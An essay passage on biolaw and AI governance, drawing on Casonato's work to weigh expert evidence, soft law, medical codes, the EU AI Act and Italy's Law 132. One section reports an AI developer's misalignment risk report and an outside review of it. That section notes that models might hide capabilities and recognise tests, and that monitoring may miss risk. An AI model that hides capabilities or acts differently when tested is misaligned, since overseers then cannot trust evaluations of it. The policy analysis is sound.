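Casonato is closer to Crisci in that he worries about losing the benefits of AI. But his strictest rule, that a human must make important discretionary decisions, is not really precautionary. A precautionary measure should loosen if later evidence is reassuring, whereas Casonato would keep the judge in bail cases even if technology overcame his technical objections.

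### When the developer holds the evidence

Casonato gives weight to findings that the relevant scientific community widely accepts. This approach works best where many researchers can examine the same thing. In medicine, they can compare trial results and repeat each other's studies, although companies pay for many of the trials and have an interest in the results.

*Biodiritto* describes a case in which Italy's competition authority found that Roche and Novartis had colluded to present two eye treatments as more different than they were, which steered patients from Avastin to the much more expensive Lucentis. The companies had played up the risks of using Avastin in the eye, so a regulator that followed every warning would have helped them. But outside researchers could obtain both drugs, and a trial funded by the US government compared them directly. Outside researchers cannot run this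 kind of test on an AI model that its developer has not released.

A case from October 2026, which is not one of Casonato's, shows how this affects his method. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Misalignment here means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating had risen from "very low" and that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

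Anthropic based its judgement partly on experience with earlier models, its own alignment tests and monitoring of how staff use the models. It acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought. Drug trials don't have the problem of test recognition, because a drug cannot behave differently when somebody is testing it.

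METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

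Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The claim that "the risk is low" is a company's assessment of its own models, and the outside reviewers who agreed with it doubted the method. By Casonato's standard, it is not yet an accepted scientific finding, so a court could give it little weight as an interposed parameter, either for or against a restriction.

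A legislature could still use the review to justify requiring better monitoring, since outside experts had found specific weaknesses. The Marche region could not point to any such findings. The legislature would also have good reason to revisit the rule soon, because limited capabilities are reassuring only as long as they stay limited. A ban on the models Anthropic assessed would be harder to defend as proportionate, since the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low.

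Giving reviewers more access solves only part of the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A parliament would therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else could check, and would lose the first benefit Casonato claims for expert procedures.

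Drug companies have trade secrets too, but they have to give their data to a public regulator before they can sell a drug. A similar rule for AI would make developers produce the evidence and let a public authority judge whether it is good enough.

Without a rule like this, the developer decides what happens when the evidence is too weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's revised safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

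## When are soft law and ethics codes enough?

In the 2014 article, Casonato distinguishes the normal delay of careful legislation from a "pathological" avoidance of legislating, in which legislators use the difficulty of the subject as an excuse for never deciding. He sets no deadline for telling the two apart, but he gives three Italian examples of what happens when no statute is passed.

### What filled the gaps in Italy

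Under Italy's 2003 privacy code, people could process genetic data only in cases that the data protection authority had authorised after consulting the health minister. Such an administrative authorisation suits genetics in principle, because experts take part and the authority can change the text without a vote in parliament. But it can still go out of date if nobody revises it. The authority issued an authorisation in February 2007, extended it several times, and adopted a new one only in June 2011.

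Judges filled the gap in the law on consent to treatment, with mixed results. In 2009 Italy's highest court of appeal held that surgeons commit no crime by performing a different operation from the one the patient agreed to, provided they follow proper medical practice, the operation succeeds and the patient had not ruled it out. In 2013 a Turin judge declined to convict doctors who had given a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion against a free and repeated refusal. The judge reasoned that the doctors had made an unavoidable mistake about the criminal law.

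Neither parliament nor the courts defined when life begins. The 2004 statute on assisted reproduction protects the rights of everyone involved, "including the conceived", but does not specify who counts as conceived or how much protection they get. Casonato criticises this omission, although he concedes that silence may sometimes be the best way to respect moral pluralism, since a definition would impose one view of the embryo on everybody.

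### Why he wants a statute, and a light one

Casonato still thinks parliament should legislate where personal rights are at stake. Parliament is elected, which gives it democratic legitimacy. People can read a statute before they act, whereas the patient in Turin learned only afterwards what legal effect his refusal had. A statute can also guarantee rights more evenly than a series of court cases.

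Casonato wants a light statute that states the principles and guarantees clearly and leaves the detail to others. One reason is that detail goes out of date. Another is that majorities can overreach, and the chapter on sources in *Biodiritto* lists a "majoritarian temptation" among the risks of legislation. In 2014 he hoped an open procedure would encourage each side to keep its non-negotiable points to a minimum. The law could protect some of those points through conscientious objection, and the parties could compromise on the rest.

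Soft law and professional codes supply much of the detail. Casonato is cautious about their status, and in the 2023 book the heading on professional and ethics codes is phrased as a question about whether they are sources of biolaw. But they have influenced Italian law. The higher courts that recognised a right to refuse life support drew on the medical profession's code and international law as well as the constitution.

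Two of Casonato's foreign examples suggest that a soft instrument can have an effect when the officials who apply it already have legal discretion. In 2000 France's national ethics committee proposed that courts should not punish someone who helps a terminally ill patient in unbearable pain to die. The proposal never became law. The English policy on assisted suicide that followed the online consultation lists conditions under which a prosecution is less likely. Parliament had not voted on that text either, but prosecutors could already decide whether to bring a case, so the policy could affect whether people were prosecuted.

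### Medical codes and company codes

AI companies and public bodies have also written many codes of ethics. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that these codes had borrowed the principles of medical ethics without the conditions that make the principles work. He listed four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

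- a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history, with shared norms of good conduct
- tested methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional ways to hold people to account

Italian medicine is an example of the last of these. Pulice (2025), in *AI e deontologia medica*, explains that nobody can practise as a doctor in Italy without joining the professional register. The professional orders that keep the registers are public bodies and can impose sanctions, defined by statute, on members who break the code. Compulsory membership limits the freedom not to join an association, which Italian law justifies by the public interests the orders protect. Software engineers usually need no licence, so a professional association can expel them without ending their careers. A company that writes its own code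 can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

Medical discipline has weaknesses too. Pulice, who helps coordinate the board advising on a new medical code, acknowledges that the disciplinary procedure is controversial and that nobody has properly reformed it. A code can also miss new problems. Zuddas (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale in medicina*, finds that the current medical code gives significant but partial answers to the questions AI raises about discrimination, consent and the care relationship.

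On the other hand, professions can act before parliaments do. The medical code contained principles on consent that parliament adopted only in 2017. In 2025 several other health professions adopted their first codes, and some of these regulate AI in detail. Under their code, radiographers must understand how their AI systems work, know what errors the systems may make, and monitor their performance. They may use AI only as a complement to human judgement, and they make the final decision on whether a scan was carried out correctly.

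These codes bind the people who use AI in hospitals but not the engineers who built it, so most of Mittelstadt's objection still holds. One reply is that legislators can hold companies accountable directly, without waiting for AI development to become a profession. The EU has since tried this with the AI Act. Casonato's suggestion in *Diritto ed etica professionale* (Casonato, 2025) is more modest. He wants doctors to join the teams that design medical AI. They would bring their professional duties with them, although the company would still decide what to build.

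### The 2025 forum on health care

Casonato's essay belongs to a BioLaw Journal forum on the law of medical AI. The forum came from a research project that aims to write guidelines with the help of health professionals. Casonato, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) explain in their introduction, *Intelligenza artificiale e medicina*, that guidelines could help doctors deal with the remaining uncertainties, provided the guidelines fit with the binding rules. Palazzini (2025), in *For a 'good' governance of AI*, links the need for participatory guidelines to the technology's speed and complexity and to uncertainty about its risks.

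Casonato wants guidance that doctors of any specialty can apply in their daily work, and he dislikes principles that are too noble and general to act on. He aligns his proposals, which cover four areas, with the medical code, technical standards, existing guidelines and the AI Act.

With patients, doctors should guard against discrimination, explain how they used AI, and keep control of the decision. Casonato cites American research on an algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk score as healthier white patients. For each duty, he looks for existing rules. Under the medical code, for example, doctors cannot delegate prescribing, and Casonato extends this to other decisions made with AI.

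The second area is society. Hospitals buy most of their AI from private companies, and Casonato fears that it could act as a "Trojan horse" for commercial interests, for instance by suggesting more expensive drugs than necessary. He asks doctors to watch for this, but they may struggle to, because a single recommendation for an expensive drug can look reasonable and the pattern would appear only across thousands of patients. Detecting it would require data on those patients' recommendations, which a guideline for doctors cannot compel a company to provide.

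His other two areas are the AI itself and the medical profession. He says doctors should help choose the training data and monitor systems in use, and that the profession needs better training. Without better training, he warns, AI could become an alibi for doctors who stop exercising their own skill and responsibility.

### How one guideline would be made

*PRO-AI in Healthcare* (Sulmicelli, 2025) closes the forum with a six-step protocol for drafting such guidelines. The drafters select experts, send them a draft, collect their comments, sort the comments by theme, revise the text, and check the result.

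Suppose a hospital wants a guideline on AI that reads scans, and the draft states that AI should support the radiologist's decision. The drafters send it to clinicians, bioethicists, hospital administrators and medical associations, chosen for their different expertise and workplaces, and ask whether each part is clear, relevant and feasible.

In Sulmicelli's example, an expert replies that a sentence of this kind is not feasible without intensive staff training. The drafters label the comment "feasibility" and place it under the theme of deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise. They then clarify the sentence, add a recommendation on training, and record both the comment and the change in a table. They also record any disagreement from a minority of experts, and can add a note or an alternative for certain settings. Finally, they check the new text for contradictions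 and may show it to a few of the original experts.

This improves the guideline, which now covers a problem the drafters had missed. But it cannot make the hospital pay for the training, or stop it from using the system before the training is complete. It also cannot settle who compensates a patient when the radiologist follows a wrong reading, or whether a patient may insist on a human reading alone. The answers divide costs and rights between people with opposing interests, and the drafters have no authority over most of them.

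Patients are also missing from the list of people who receive the draft, although Sulmicelli concludes that the method can include them. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence puts its drafts online and invites registered organisations to comment. Sulmicelli prefers a closed consultation because experienced people give more practical advice. That is reasonable for questions of feasibility, but experts may not think to ask whether patients want the system at all. The Montréal Declaration of 2018, a statement of principles for AI, involved more than 500 citizens, experts and others in 15 workshops. Similar workshops would suit this broader question better.

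Who helps write guidelines matters all the more because guidelines can gain legal weight. *La medicina difensiva al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) cites a 2023 ruling in which Italy's highest court of appeal treated a doctor as negligent for not following guidelines. If courts treated AI guidelines the same way, a text agreed on by a few experts could help decide a criminal trial.

Desantis (2025), in *Linee guida, intelligenza artificiale e medicina*, makes the general case against relying on soft law. People often cannot tell who is responsible for a guideline, whether judges have to apply it, or how to challenge it in court. Rules on one subject also end up scattered across many documents. His main example is the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI practices that the AI Act prohibits. They run to 140 pages and are officially non-binding, yet they have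 a date of "entry into application". He thinks they settle the meaning of the Act before judges and officials can interpret it.

Desantis does not want to abolish guidelines, and he accepts that parliaments struggle to keep up with technical subjects. His criticism, taken with Casonato's preference for a light statute, suggests that a guideline is enough only when binding law has already settled who has which rights and who is responsible for harm, leaving the guideline to cover how to do the job well. Neither of them puts it in these terms.

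### The AI Act

The case for flexible rules is stronger for AI than for most of medicine, because the technology changes faster. Mobilio (2020), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e i rischi di una "disruption" della regolamentazione giuridica*, argues that law made only of commands and sanctions reacts to AI's harms after they happen, and may not fit the sector. He does not want to leave regulation to the market either, because a handful of large companies would then regulate themselves. He wants binding law, ethics and technical rules to work together, without any of them replacing another.

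Casonato judged the EU's proposal by a similar standard in 2021. In his part of the article with Barbara Marchetti, he favours a regulation, which applies directly and uniformly in every member state, combined with ways to keep it current. The Commission could amend the annexes that define high-risk systems without the full legislative procedure, and it would review the whole law every five years. Companies could test new systems under official supervision in "sandboxes". Casonato compares these arrangements with Canada's directive on automated decisions, which the government reviews every six months.

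Soft law also helped prepare the Act. An EU expert group published guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2019, and the Commission consulted on a policy paper in 2020. Desantis complains that the Act largely ratified what soft-law documents had already laid down. But this is also one of the better arguments for soft law, because those documents let the EU discuss and revise its principles before attaching fines to them.

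The final Act still leaves much of the detail to softer instruments. For high-risk systems, it sets general requirements, and European standards bodies write technical standards for meeting them. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Companies may use another method, but must then show that it works. In *Le norme tecniche armonizzate nei sistemi di Intelligenza artificiale per la sanità*, part of the health care forum, Iannuzzi (2025) describes a shift from private self-regulation to "co-regulation", in which EU legislation sets the purpose and limits of the standards.

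Some of these standards involve more than engineering. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". Engineers can measure how much worse a diagnostic system performs for a small ethnic group, but how large a gap to accept is a question about equality. By Casonato's reasoning, a standards body should not answer it.

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the code some of the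 backing that Mittelstadt found missing from AI ethics in 2019, because a company that ignores the code still has to satisfy the Commission.

The rules for high-risk systems do not have that backing yet. In *AI Act*, Casonato (2025) expected them to apply in the summer of 2026 or 2027. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards, which are among the flexible instruments the law relies on to stay current, were not ready.

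In Casonato's terms, this postponement looks more like normal delay than flight, since the EU has made its choices and fixed new dates. Until those dates, Italian radiographers have a professional duty to supervise AI, but the makers of some of their systems do not have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight. A second postponement would be harder to defend.

Hospitals can narrow this gap themselves. In an essay for the health care forum, Marchetti advises health authorities to interpret "high risk" as broadly as possible and to apply the Act's requirements to every system that could affect the care relationship. They could write those requirements into their purchasing contracts, which would bind suppliers before the Act does. Large hospitals could probably insist on this more easily than small ones.

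### Italy's Law 132 of 2025

Italy has also passed its own AI statute, Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) describes it as the first general framework law on AI in an EU member state. The official text, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), opens by promoting the correct, transparent, responsible and human-centred use of AI. The Sondrio bar association's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* notes that the law sets principles and adds no obligations beyond those of the EU.

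That is close to the light statute Casonato had asked for in medicine, and it makes some of the choices he thinks belong to parliament. In health care, AI may support diagnosis and treatment, but the doctor always makes the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. In court, only a judge may interpret the law, assess the evidence and rule.

The law does not specify how much a doctor must tell the patient about the system, or when. A guideline could reasonably fill that gap, because parliament has already established the right, and doctors and patients know best what makes an explanation useful. It would do less to stop doctors from simply approving whatever the system suggests. A guideline could recommend more time for each scan, but only the hospital or health service can provide it.
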